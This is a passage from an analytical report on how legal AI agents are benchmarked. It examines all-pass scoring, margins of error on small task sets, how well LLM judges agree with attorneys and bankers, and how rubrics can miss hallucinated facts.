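This is why a near-pass rate is useful. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* defines it as the share of tasks on which an agent misses at most one criterion, or at most two. A task counts as zero if the agent's work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance.

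The leader on Vals AI's board missed an average of 3.7% of about 60 criteria per task, or 2.2 criteria. If misses fell at random, 10% of its drafts would miss no criteria, 24% would miss one and 27% would miss two, for a total of about 62%. The total is also about 62% if some rubrics are short and others long, an assumption that fits the actual all-pass rate better. By this rough estimate, perhaps six in ten of the agent's drafts missed at most two criteria, although only 27% missed none.

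A published result on easier work is consistent with this. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 Launches, Sets New Legal AI Benchmarks* (Ding, 2026) reports that the model had a perfect score on 43% of BigLaw Bench results and scored above 0.80 on 88%, so about 45% of the results were good but imperfect.

How serious two gaps are depends on what is missing. In Legal Research Bench, about 27 of every 100 answers from the thirteen models were fully correct. Another 39 missed only criteria worth one or two points, and 4 met every criterion but had a bad citation. The remaining 30, about 41% of the failures, missed at least one criterion worth three points, such as the central legal conclusion.

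This suggests that many failed drafts need more than light editing. Still, most of the failed answers had all the top-weight points, so some failures are probably more useful than others. Harvey seems to accept that incomplete work can help. According to Blockchain News, it found on an earlier research benchmark that answers became unhelpful once they met less than 60% of the criteria.

Nothing marks the drafts that have serious gaps. Drozdov and colleagues warn that a fluent, well-organised answer can appear authoritative even when its main conclusion is wrong. A lawyer who checks only for small gaps would miss the larger ones. The near-pass rate is therefore a fair measure for reviewed work only if the reviewer checks the central points of every draft, and the firm has to include that time in the cost.

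### Longer rubrics and lower scores

On Legal Research Bench, agents fully answered 41.8% of the questions with six or fewer criteria, but only 15.2% of those with thirteen or more. An agent that met each criterion independently 86.5% of the time would show a similar decline, fully answering 42% of questions with six criteria and 15% of those with thirteen. The benchmark's two groups also include questions with fewer than six criteria and more than thirteen, so the real decline is a little gentler than independence predicts.

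Harder questions also tend to have longer rubrics. Drozdov and colleagues tried to separate length from difficulty with a statistical model that also accounts for the number of sources, the area of law and whether the question requires reconciling authorities. In that model, each extra criterion multiplies the odds of a fully correct answer by 0.89. Seven extra criteria would lower a 41.8% chance to about 24%, so length alone doesn't explain the whole drop to 15.2%.

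Rubric length is also one reason all-pass rates from LAB and Legal Research Bench can't be compared directly. In the table above, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on LAB-AA than on Legal Research Bench by the share of criteria met, but much worse by the all-pass rate.

The number of criteria is partly the rubric writer's choice, but how the writer divides them doesn't always affect the all-pass rate. Suppose the Marlow rubric requires the memo to state that the landlord must consent before closing. If the grader makes no mistakes, splitting this into one criterion for the consent and another for the timing doesn't change the rate, because the memo needs both points either way. Adding a new requirement, such as a table of contract dates, makes the task harder to pass. A firm that doesn't care about the table would then see a lower score for a memo that is just as useful to it.

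### How grading errors add up

All-pass grading magnifies graders' mistakes. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a document meets, and that its errors are independent. Some real judges make more errors than this. A perfect document with 60 criteria would pass with probability 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%, so the judge would fail 45% of such documents. It would fail only 9% of perfect documents with 9.4 criteria, the average for a Legal Research Bench question, and about 4% with APEX-Agents' four criteria.

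The errors may not be independent. A judge that can't read a spreadsheet properly will probably reject many criteria in the same task. The all-pass rate for perfect work could be anywhere from 99%, if all the errors fall on 1% of the tasks, to 40%, if no task has more than one error. Testers can measure the effect directly by having the judge grade the reference answers. When Vidgen and colleagues did this, their judge accepted every criterion for all 480 tasks. That is reassuring for APEX-Agents, but experts had already checked those answers against the rubrics, and an agent's unusual but correct answer may be harder to grade.

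False passes raise the score much less than false fails lower it. A draft that misses two criteria passes only if the judge wrongly passes both and makes no mistake on the other 58. At a 1% error rate in each direction, that would happen about once in 18,000 such drafts. A judge that errs equally often in both directions on single criteria is therefore far too strict on a whole task.

Using more judges helps only if they vote on each criterion. Vals AI follows Harvey's method, in which two judges each decide whether the agent passed the whole task, and the score is the average of their decisions. Averaging makes the score steadier, but if each judge fails 45% of perfect work, the average failure rate is still 45%. If three independent judges each misjudged 1% of criteria and the majority decided each criterion, only about 2% of perfect work would fail.

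Errors in the rubric have the same effect as a judge that always marks a criterion as failed. The 17 unsolvable criteria that Harvey removed from its private test were only about 0.2% of the roughly 7,200 criteria in its 120 tasks. If they were all in one task, a perfect agent could have completed 99% of the tasks. If they were in 17 different tasks, the maximum was 86%, as calculated earlier. The errors could therefore have lowered an agent's score by anywhere from 0 to 14 percentage points, depending on how they were spread and whether the agent would otherwise have completed the affected tasks.

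The faults probably lowered real scores by less, because agents would have failed most of the affected tasks anyway. If those tasks were otherwise no harder than the rest, an agent that could complete 27% of tasks on a sound test would have scored at least 23% on the faulty one. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 4.7's original 7.1% would have been at most 8.3% on a sound test. Faulty criteria are a good reason to distrust small differences between scores, but they don't explain why agents failed most of LAB's tasks.

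### The margin of error on 120 tasks

Any set of 120 tasks is a small sample of legal work, and another set would give a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

Standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of tasks)

The standard error of a 27.1% score on 120 tasks is 4.1 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors in each direction runs from 19% to 35%, and a range calculated this way covers the true value about 95% of the time. Gemini 4 Neon, in eighth place on Vals AI's board, scored 19.6%, which is inside that range. These figures assume that the 120 tasks are a random sample, which they aren't, so the uncertainty about a real firm's work is larger.

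When LAB-AA launched in July 2026, 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks, so the all-pass rate could not distinguish between them. A model with no successes in 120 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 2.5%. A model that completes no tasks may also do much of the work correctly. In Hugging Face's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro with the standard harness completed none of 100 tasks but met 63.4% of the criteria.

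Results for single practice areas are far less certain, because the private test has only five tasks in each of its 24 areas. At a true rate of 27%, the standard error for five tasks is 20 percentage points. An agent equally good in all 24 areas would, by chance, score zero in about five and 60% or more in about three, so a chart of its results would make it look much better at some kinds of law than others.

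Averaging over many models doesn't make up for having few tasks. Vals AI reports that its 44 models completed an average of 30.5% of the tasks in energy and natural resources, the highest figure for any area. But they all attempted the same five tasks, which may just have been easy. On Legal Research Bench, models often failed on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.40 between their results. Drozdov and colleagues' figures imply that the 5,369 answers from thirteen models contain about as much information about average difficulty as 926 independent answers would.

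Harvey drew a strong conclusion from small groups of tasks. Grupen and colleagues divided the practice areas into three equal groups, and a different model led each: GPT-5.5 in regulated industries and emerging companies, Claude Opus 4.7 in corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in privacy, tax and private clients. The researchers concluded that the strongest legal products would have to combine several models "from the start".

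If the test had 120 tasks, each of the three groups had about 40. GPT-5.5's overall score of 2.1% would then mean it completed two or three tasks in the entire test, so it led one group by completing three at most. If four models were equally good and chance alone decided which came first in each group, the three groups would have three different leaders 37.5% of the time (3/4 × 2/4). These results are therefore very weak evidence that models have different strengths in law, though they may well have them. Harvey sells a product that can combine models, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that their strengths differ.

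The same article compares all-pass rates between runs in which agents did and didn't show certain behaviours. Rates were 1.5 points higher on average when agents checked a draft and then revised it, and 0.8 points higher when they only added a check. They were 0.4 points higher when agents read more than 90% of the documents before drafting. Searching the files, using code for analysis and returning to the sources after drafting were each associated with rates 0.3 points higher. Rates were 1.2 points lower when agents drafted without a later check, and 0.5 points lower when they made five or more tool calls at once.

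One task out of 120 is worth 0.83 points, so most of these differences are about one task or less per model. Grupen and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. If they used 600 runs, 120 for each of the five models whose scores they published, and half of the runs showed a given behaviour, the average all-pass rate of 3.9% would imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between runs with and without that behaviour. Even the largest effect would be smaller than that. To detect a difference of 0.3 points with reasonable confidence, they would need more than 30,000 runs in each group.

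Opus 4.7 revised its own work more visibly than the other models and also had the highest score, so runs with revision may have done better just because more of them came from the best model. Checking a draft quite plausibly improves it, as it does for people, but more runs wouldn't show whether it does. That would require the same model to do the same tasks with and without the check.

### Comparing models on the same questions

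Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of the noise, since neither can get an easier set by luck. Drozdov and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model passed and the other failed, and tests whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would.

The order of the top two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, isn't settled, because coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as their 52 to 39 about 17% of the time. The standard error of the 2.9-point gap between them is about 2.3 points because both models answered the same questions. It would be about 3.4 points if each had answered its own random set of 413 questions.

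Of the twelve pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, only two differed significantly at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in third place, beat GLM-5.2 by 57 questions to 27, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in tenth place, beat Kimi K2.6 by 43 to 21. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the results support tiers rather than a strict order. Using these two gaps as boundaries would put three models in the top tier, seven in the middle and three at the bottom. Models within a tier aren't necessarily equal. GLM-5.2, at 31.2%, is probably better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 20.8%, even though no two neighbours between them differ clearly.

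APEX-Agents has more tasks and more runs, but its leaderboard has a similar pattern. Vidgen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of the eight models they tested and corrected for the number of comparisons, because with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Twenty pairs differed significantly, but only two of the seven pairs of models next to each other in the ranking did. Gemini 3 Flash, with 24.0%, was not clearly better than GPT-5.2, with 23.0%.

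Harvey (2026) called Claude Opus 5's score of 11.7% on LAB "a meaningful step up" from earlier Opus models. According to Ding, Opus 4.8 had scored 10.4%, a difference of one or two tasks out of 120. Even if Opus 5 completed every task that Opus 4.8 did and two more, that would be weak evidence of improvement, because when two equally good models differ on two tasks, the same model completes both half the time. The gain over Opus 4.7's 7.1% is five or six tasks, so it is more likely to be real.

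### Passing once and passing every time

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. To measure this, Vidgen and colleagues ran each model eight times on each of the 480 APEX-Agents tasks. They report *Pass@1*, the average success rate of a single attempt, which is what an ordinary all-pass rate estimates. They also report *Pass@8*, the share of tasks the agent completed at least once in eight attempts, and *pass^8*, the share it completed all eight times.

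| Model | Average attempt (pass@1) | At least once in eight (pass@8) | All eight times (pass^8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2% | 32.9% | 4.7% |

If Gemini 3 Flash had a 24% chance on every task, it would complete 89% of them at least once in eight attempts and almost none of them all eight times. The actual figures are much closer together because some tasks are much harder for the agent than others. It completed 13% of the tasks in every attempt, 63% in none, and 23% in only some. In that last group, it succeeded in about 45% of attempts.

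Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same average, but Opus's successes were concentrated on fewer tasks, which it completed more consistently. These were the models of January 2026, and scores have risen since. Harvey's article on Tenet gives a published score of 58.8% for Kimi K3 on the legal tasks. That score is also an average over single attempts, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks Kimi K3 would complete every time.

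The relevant figure depends on how a firm uses the agent. A firm that needs a single memo on Marlow's contracts runs the agent once, so pass@1 is the relevant figure. Pass@8 would be relevant only if someone could pick the one complete memo out of eight, which may take longer than writing the memo. Pass^8 matters most to a firm that tries an agent on one of its own files, likes the result and then wants to rely on the agent. About 44% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful attempts were on tasks that it failed at least once, so one good trial doesn't show that the agent will do that job reliably.

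Most of the legal scores come from single attempts. Drozdov and colleagues ran each model once per question, and *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, lists one run per task for LAB-AA. Artificial Analysis runs its version of APEX-Agents three times. An agent gets credit for a question on AA-AnalystAgent, the company's data-analysis test, only if it answers correctly in all five runs.

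Repeating a test measures consistency but does little to narrow the margin of error. With eight runs per task, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0%, with a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 points. With a single run per task, the margin would have been about 3.8 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, so a more precise all-pass rate for legal work would require more tasks, and precise results by practice area would require many more than five tasks in each area.

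## Whether rubrics and LLM judges agree with experts

More tasks would make an all-pass rate more precise, but they wouldn't correct for an LLM judge that misapplies the rubric or a rubric that rewards the wrong things. For example, the Marlow rubric requires the memo to state that the landlord must consent before closing. A judge might pass a memo that mentions the consent but not the timing, and a lawyer regrading the memo could catch that mistake. Regrading would not catch a fault in the rubric itself, such as the lack of a criterion against inventing clauses. Researchers can therefore test a judge by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same criteria, but to test a rubric they need some other evidence of which work is better.

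### Three attorneys, three judges and 341 criteria

Drozdov and colleagues tested three models as judges before choosing one for Legal Research Bench. Three attorneys and the three models each graded 341 criteria across 45 answers to 15 questions, and the attorneys' majority verdict counted as correct. By that standard, the answers met 231 criteria and missed 110. The error counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

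| Judge | Agreement with the attorneys' majority | Cohen's kappa | False passes (of 110 unmet criteria) | False fails (of 231 met criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | 0.715 | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 0.726 | 10 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | 0.708 | 11 | 35 |

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the criteria and the attorneys passed 67.7%. Two graders who handed out passes at random at those rates would agree on 55.8% of the criteria, so:

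κ = (0.874 − 0.558) ÷ (1 − 0.558) = 0.715

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges' kappas are too close to rank the judges reliably from 341 criteria. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 because its errors were the most balanced and its pass rate was closest to the attorneys'. It still accepted 17% of the criteria that the attorneys considered unmet and rejected 10% of those they considered met. Both error rates are far above the 1% in the earlier example of how judge errors add up.

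### One attorney and a majority of attorneys

Pairs of attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4% of the criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.644. All three LLM judges scored higher than that against the attorneys' majority verdict, but this doesn't show that they grade better than the attorneys. A majority is easier to agree with than one person, because voting removes many of the odd verdicts that individuals give.

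The attorneys' own figures show how much easier it is. On each criterion, either all three attorneys agree or two outvote the third. If they split on a share s of the criteria, then:

- Average agreement between two attorneys = 1 − 2s/3
- Average agreement between one attorney and the majority = 1 − s/3

Pairs of attorneys agreed 83.4% of the time, which means the attorneys split on about 25% of the criteria. The average attorney therefore agreed with the majority on 91.7% of all the criteria, more than any LLM judge did. This comparison slightly favors the attorneys, because each attorney's own vote helps form the majority.

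The fairest test would compare the judge with one attorney at a time. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.4's average agreement with a single attorney must be between 79% and 87.5%, depending on how often it sided with the majority when the attorneys split. The attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time, which is in the middle of that range, so GPT-5.4 may be slightly better or slightly worse than a second attorney at predicting an attorney's verdict.

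(In their text, Drozdov and colleagues describe the 83.4% as agreement with the majority, but their results table describes it as agreement between pairs. The table is more likely to be right, because the other reading would mean that the attorneys split on half of the criteria.)

### Agreement on whole answers

GPT-5.4 and the attorneys agreed on whether an answer met every criterion for 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%). The judge made 43 errors on single criteria, but many of them didn't change the verdict because the answer failed anyway. For example, if an answer misses three criteria and the judge wrongly passes one of them and wrongly fails a fourth, the judge still reaches the same verdict as the attorneys, for partly different reasons.

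When most answers fail, graders also often agree by chance. The weakest model on Legal Research Bench got 12.6% of the questions completely right. If that figure is accurate, a judge that failed all of the model's answers without reading them would be correct 87% of the time. On LAB, where Claude Opus 4.7 first completed 7.1% of the tasks, such a judge would be correct 93% of the time. Raw agreement on whole tasks is therefore hard to interpret without a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

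Here the kappa was 0.710, which implies about 16 of the 45 answers passed, assuming fewer than half did. A judge that failed every answer would have agreed with the attorneys 64% of the time and had a kappa of zero, so GPT-5.4 distinguished complete answers from incomplete ones. But with only 45 answers, the 86.7% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The attorneys also came from the group that wrote and reviewed the benchmark, and outsiders might read its criteria differently.

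### Judges and their own model families

An LLM judge may favour work by models from the same company. GPT-5.4 grades two other OpenAI models on Legal Research Bench, so such a preference could affect the ranking. Drozdov and colleagues report no leniency of this kind, citing the fact that each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own company's models. But low agreement could also result from leniency, because a judge that wrongly passed bad answers from those models would disagree with the attorneys more often. Separate counts of false passes and false fails for each company's models would be better evidence.

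To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges in several of its tests. On its version of LAB, the judges are GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis found "minimal self-preference" among them and averages their verdicts to limit what remains.

Averaging the judges' scores reduces a bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge's pass rate for its own company's drafts were six percentage points too high, models from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would each gain two points, and models from Google and Meta would gain nothing. That two-point gain is nearly as large as the 2.2-point gap between second and fifth place on the leaderboard.

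### What a judge can find in a spreadsheet

The judge on Legal Research Bench reads a written answer. Workbooks and slides are harder to give to a language model, and Dücker and colleagues used BankerVerifierBench to test how well automatic graders grade them. They ran an agent once on each of the benchmark's 24 tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12 and GLM-5 for the other 12. Two practising investment bankers opened the resulting files and independently judged them against all 2,464 criteria. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary.

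The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, well above the attorneys' 0.644. This is probably because many of the banking criteria concern plain facts. Experts are less likely to disagree about whether a figure is within 5% of $102.1 billion than about whether an answer has stated a legal exception correctly.

Dücker and colleagues compared four *verifiers*, programs that give an LLM judge the agent's work and collect its verdicts:

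- AutoRubric supplies a record of everything the agent did, but not the finished files. The record may show the agent creating a chart without showing that its labels overlap.
- Archipelago, the grader from APEX-Agents, supplies text extracted from the files, which may leave out the formulas.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens the files, but follows a workflow that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, the team's own verifier, lets the judge choose which files to open and run code on a copy of them, so it can inspect the formulas directly.

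The table shows how often each verifier disagreed with the final human labels when all four used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge.

| Verifier | All criteria | Figures copied from the brief or data | Appearance and style | Values traced between sheets or files | Accounting conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 9.2% | 4.8% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 10.9% |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | 5.3% | 16.2% | 14.5% | 13.0% |
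| AutoRubric | 11.1% | 5.9% | 17.0% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 23.9% |

Opening the files helped Gandalf only slightly. It was about one percentage point better than Archipelago overall, and slightly worse at tracing values between files, where access to the formulas should matter most. One likely reason is that many criteria state the expected value, so extracted text is often enough to check them. Gandalf had a clearer advantage in cost. A full grading pass over the 24 tasks cost $9.81, compared with $46.73 for Archipelago and $80.92 for AutoRubric. Generating the agents' work had cost $14.36.

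Access mattered more on a second, unpublished set of tasks, in which agents managed schedules and contacted people. An extract from the files may not show whether the agent sent a message or created a calendar entry. Archipelago's error rate rose to 21.8% on these tasks, while Gandalf's was 5.3%, so a verifier that works well on one benchmark can do badly on another.

Vals AI had a similar problem with legal files when it ran LAB. The judges could not grade changes marked in a contract until the software preserved Word's tracked insertions and deletions. Without this tracking, a contract from which the agent had deleted a clause could look the same as one that never contained the clause.

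Gandalf's developers had an interest in its success, but results from an outside tool support their general approach. RewardKit, from the Harbor project, also lets a judge inspect the files freely. It performed as well as Gandalf with three of four judge models and slightly worse with the fourth, and it cost 24% to 44% less.

Neither tool is accurate enough to replace a banker. Gandalf differed from the final labels on 9.2% of the criteria, while each of the two bankers differed on about 4%, assuming the senior reviewer usually sided with one of them.

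### The same accuracy with a different score

An error rate doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf made about 115 false passes and 111 false fails. These almost cancelled out, so it marked 66.4% of the criteria as met, compared with 66.3% for the human graders.

With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, Gandalf made about 22 false passes and 266 false fails. Dücker and colleagues rate verifiers mainly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding unmet criteria and penalises false alarms. On F1, the two judges were too close to separate, at 0.864 and 0.849. Yet GPT-6.1 Sol would have put the share of criteria met at about 56%, lowering the agents' score by ten points without any change in their work.

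A judge that works well with one verifier can also work poorly with another, depending on how the verifier supplies evidence. Archipelago's F1 was 0.852 with Gemini 3 Flash but only 0.765 with GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 was one of the best judges for Gandalf. The figures imply that Archipelago with GPT-5.4 rejected about 24% of the criteria that the work met. GPT-5.4 may have treated anything missing from the extracted text as missing from the workbook.

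BankerToolBench's rubrics have about a hundred criteria each, so with any of these judges, the share of tasks on which an agent passes every criterion would mostly measure grading errors. Grading errors affect partial-credit scores less, but comparing two agents is still reliable only if the same judge and verifier graded both.

### Scoring a draft or comparing two

Even a judge that applied every criterion as an expert would could give misleading scores if the criteria missed what makes legal work good. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better work receives higher rubric scores than worse work. The team came from Stanford, the data company Snorkel AI and Harvey, which supplied 30 BigLaw Bench tasks and their rubrics. Sixteen tasks concern transactions, such as revising an indemnity clause in the client's favour, and fourteen concern litigation, such as drafting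 questions for choosing a jury.

The researchers needed answers whose quality they knew without using either grading method, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels. The instructions differed only in whether they asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions at each level for each task.

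Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then assessed the answers. On one task, a lawyer would use the rubric to score three answers, one from each level. On the next, the same lawyer would compare three answers two at a time and pick the better one in each pair. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

| Measure | Comparing two answers | Scoring with the rubric |
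|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Higher-level answer came out ahead (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if a task's three levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap places, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is only a little better than chance.

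The contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 exaggerates the difference for a single grader, because these figures combine the judgments of many lawyers. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently has a 66.9% chance of picking the higher level, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubrics much less, and their average scores put only 57% of the pairs in the intended order. The 12.7-point gap between 66.9% and 54.2% (95% range 6.7 to 18.6 points) better reflects the difference for one lawyer grading one pair.

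### How much of the advantage was length

The "excellent" answers were typically about twice as long as the "intermediate" ones. The longer answer was the higher-level one in 99.3% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have scored higher than every lawyer.

To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer from each pair and had the model write a new lower-level answer that was longer than it. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new answers. They preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% originally.

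The researchers estimate the two effects with a simple model. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, and suppose that length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one:

- Before the reversal: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
- After the reversal: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. With length balanced, the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. This comparison isn't fair either, because a longer answer also has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, and nobody rescored the new answers with the rubrics. Some of the extra length may also have been useful analysis. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better comparing answers would be than scoring them with rubrics if the answers were equally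 long.

The lawyers may have relied on length because they worked quickly. The median comparison took less than two minutes, although the two answers typically differed by about 600 words. Each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, which saved some reading, but many lawyers must still have skimmed.

Harvey's own comparisons suggest that lawyers don't always prefer longer answers. In BigLaw Bench: Arena, its internal comparison system, three to ten lawyers review each pair of answers and explain their choices. Harvey says Deep Research models commonly lose to other systems there, even though lawyers rate the models' long, detailed answers highly for intelligence.

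### Other objections to the result

A model told to produce excellent work may not do so. An attorney with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences between the levels realistic, but the other lawyers' choices support this only weakly. When two lawyers compared the same two levels, they favoured the same one 55.3% of the time, about the rate expected if each independently had a two-in-three chance of choosing the higher level.

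Experience didn't improve agreement with the intended order either. The three lawyers with up to three years of practice chose the higher level 74.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for the seven with at least twenty years. These groups are tiny, but if the intended order closely matched legal quality, the most experienced lawyers should not have agreed with it least often.

The six qualities also rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. When Yang and colleagues gave the qualities different levels within the same answer, comparison still led by a similar margin, but GPT-5.4 was the only grader for those answers.

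JudgmentBench's rubrics differ from LAB's. They came from the older BigLaw Bench, award and deduct points, and have between 2 and 26 criteria. The rubric for one task, identifying which provisions of a services agreement a change of control would trigger, has three criteria, compared with 57 for LAB's Crestview memo. LAB's longer rubrics may separate good work from bad more effectively, and LAB applies an all-pass rule to them instead of adding up points. JudgmentBench therefore doesn't show that LAB's rubrics fail, but it is a reason to test them in the same way.

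The old rubrics did badly for a reason that may well apply to newer ones. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they got the same score about three quarters of the time. The criteria mostly reward an answer for containing a required point, and Claude usually either included the point at all three levels or omitted it at all three. The researchers examined 84 criteria more closely and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities, mostly completeness, so an answer could gain little from deeper analysis or a clearer recommendation.

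Deductions changed the lawyers' rubric rankings very little but had a large effect when GPT-5.4 graded. From the lowest quality level to the highest, GPT-5.4 awarded an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points and deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the "excellent" answers last. GPT-5.4 may have deducted too much from long answers, or those answers may have contained more errors, in which case the intended order was partly wrong.

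With only three levels to rank, small differences in score can change the rank correlation a lot. A task with those average net scores would have a correlation of −0.5, although the levels differ by just 0.3 points. The share of pairs in the right order is less sensitive to this, and comparison also does better on that measure.

All eight LLM judges in the study recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer 89.0% of the time, but its rubric scores ranked that answer higher only 46.5% of the time. However, a judge that favored long answers would have done even better than 89.0%, so the comparison results are less impressive than they look.

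A comparison also can't show whether either answer is good enough. A partner could rightly prefer Marlow Memo B to Memo A and still be unable to send it, because it omits the customer's 60-day period. Comparisons can help a firm choose between two agents, but the firm needs a fixed standard to decide whether to rely on one. A rubric at least shows which requirement the agent missed.

### Whose standard the rubric applies

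Experts at different institutions may also want different rubrics for the same question. Lee and colleagues point out that a finance rubric reflects one institution's view of what matters and the correct figures as of one date, though later filings can change those figures. Their FinAutoRubric uses AI agents to research, write and check a rubric for each question, following guidance that an institution can change.

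One of their examples asks for two debt ratios for the retailer QVC. The draft rubric gave 25 points to each ratio and another 25 to the twelve-month figure in the denominator. A reviewing agent raised each ratio to 30 points, cut the twelve-month figure to 15, and dropped a requirement to trace every input to a primary filing because the question hadn't asked for that. A bank that insists on primary filings would want to restore the requirement, so an answer that took its inputs from a news report could fail under that bank's rubric and pass under another's, even if both judges graded perfectly.

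### Why a rubric can miss invented facts

Suppose a Marlow memo meets all ten criteria but also says that the software licence ends when the company changes owner, although the licence has no such clause. The buyer might delay the deal to negotiate with a supplier that has no right to object. The memo would still score 100%, because each criterion only covers whether a required point is present. This kind of rubric can even encourage made-up claims, since any extra statement might meet a criterion and a false one loses no points.

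The older BigLaw Bench rubrics subtracted points for hallucinations. Harvey explained that the effort of correcting errors can make an otherwise complete draft less useful. Harvey's *BigLaw Bench Hallucinations* instead reports hallucinations separately, as a rate per sentence. Even a rate that sounds low, such as one invented statement in every 500 sentences, would mean an average of 0.4 invented statements per 200-sentence memo.

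LAB's original scoring rule had no such deduction. In version 1.1 of its LAB test, Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to add a check that compares every document an agent submits with the task's source files. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | All-pass rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
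| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Among the top fifteen models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria, so a buyer who looked only at that measure would choose it. But it also had the most material hallucinations. If these were spread randomly across its drafts, only about one in five drafts would have none. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the check could have affected at most 6% of the tasks, or about seven of the 120.

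The check probably lowered Muse Spark's all-pass rate a great deal. On Vals AI's version of LAB, which follows Harvey's original grading rule, Gemini 4 Argon met a similar share of the criteria (96.3%) and completed 27.1% of the tasks. This comparison is rough because the two versions use different judges and criteria.

According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred. Harvey does not appear to have published these studies. The closest published work is its 2025 article on BigLaw Bench: Arena, which sorts lawyers' reasons for their choices into alignment, trust, presentation and intelligence. Trust includes things like citations that let the reader verify a claim. But Harvey reports that intelligence was the main reason lawyers preferred its best system. The article therefore doesn't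 confirm the later finding about hallucinations, though it doesn't contradict it, since the systems and tasks may have been different.

Preference votes can also miss invented content, because lawyers can only object to what they notice. A lawyer who compares two Marlow memos in two minutes is unlikely to open the software licence, and may think the memo with the invented clause is more thorough. Checking the memos against the source files helps catch inventions that both rubrics and quick comparisons can miss.

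The new check has limits too. It compares drafts only with the source files, so it may miss a false statement about legal authorities outside the folder. It also requires deciding whether each error is material, and lawyers could dispute those decisions just as they could dispute LAB's severity ratings. The eight OpenAI entries in the top fifteen, some of them the same model at different settings, had between 0.03 and 0.09 material hallucinations per task, while the other seven entries all had at least 0.36. OpenAI's models may really hallucinate that much less, which lawyers could test by regrading a sample of drafts from each company's models without knowing which model wrote them.

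## How scores change with the tester, the software and training

Harvey, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have all tested models on LAB's 120 private tasks, so their results can be compared on the same work. Nine models appear both on Vals AI's leaderboard of 19 November 2026 and among the top fifteen entries on Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard. Both leaderboards report all-pass rates, but Artificial Analysis also gives a task zero if the work contains a material hallucination. The Artificial Analysis scores below are for each model at its highest listed effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons.

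| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task | Vals AI score adjusted for hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
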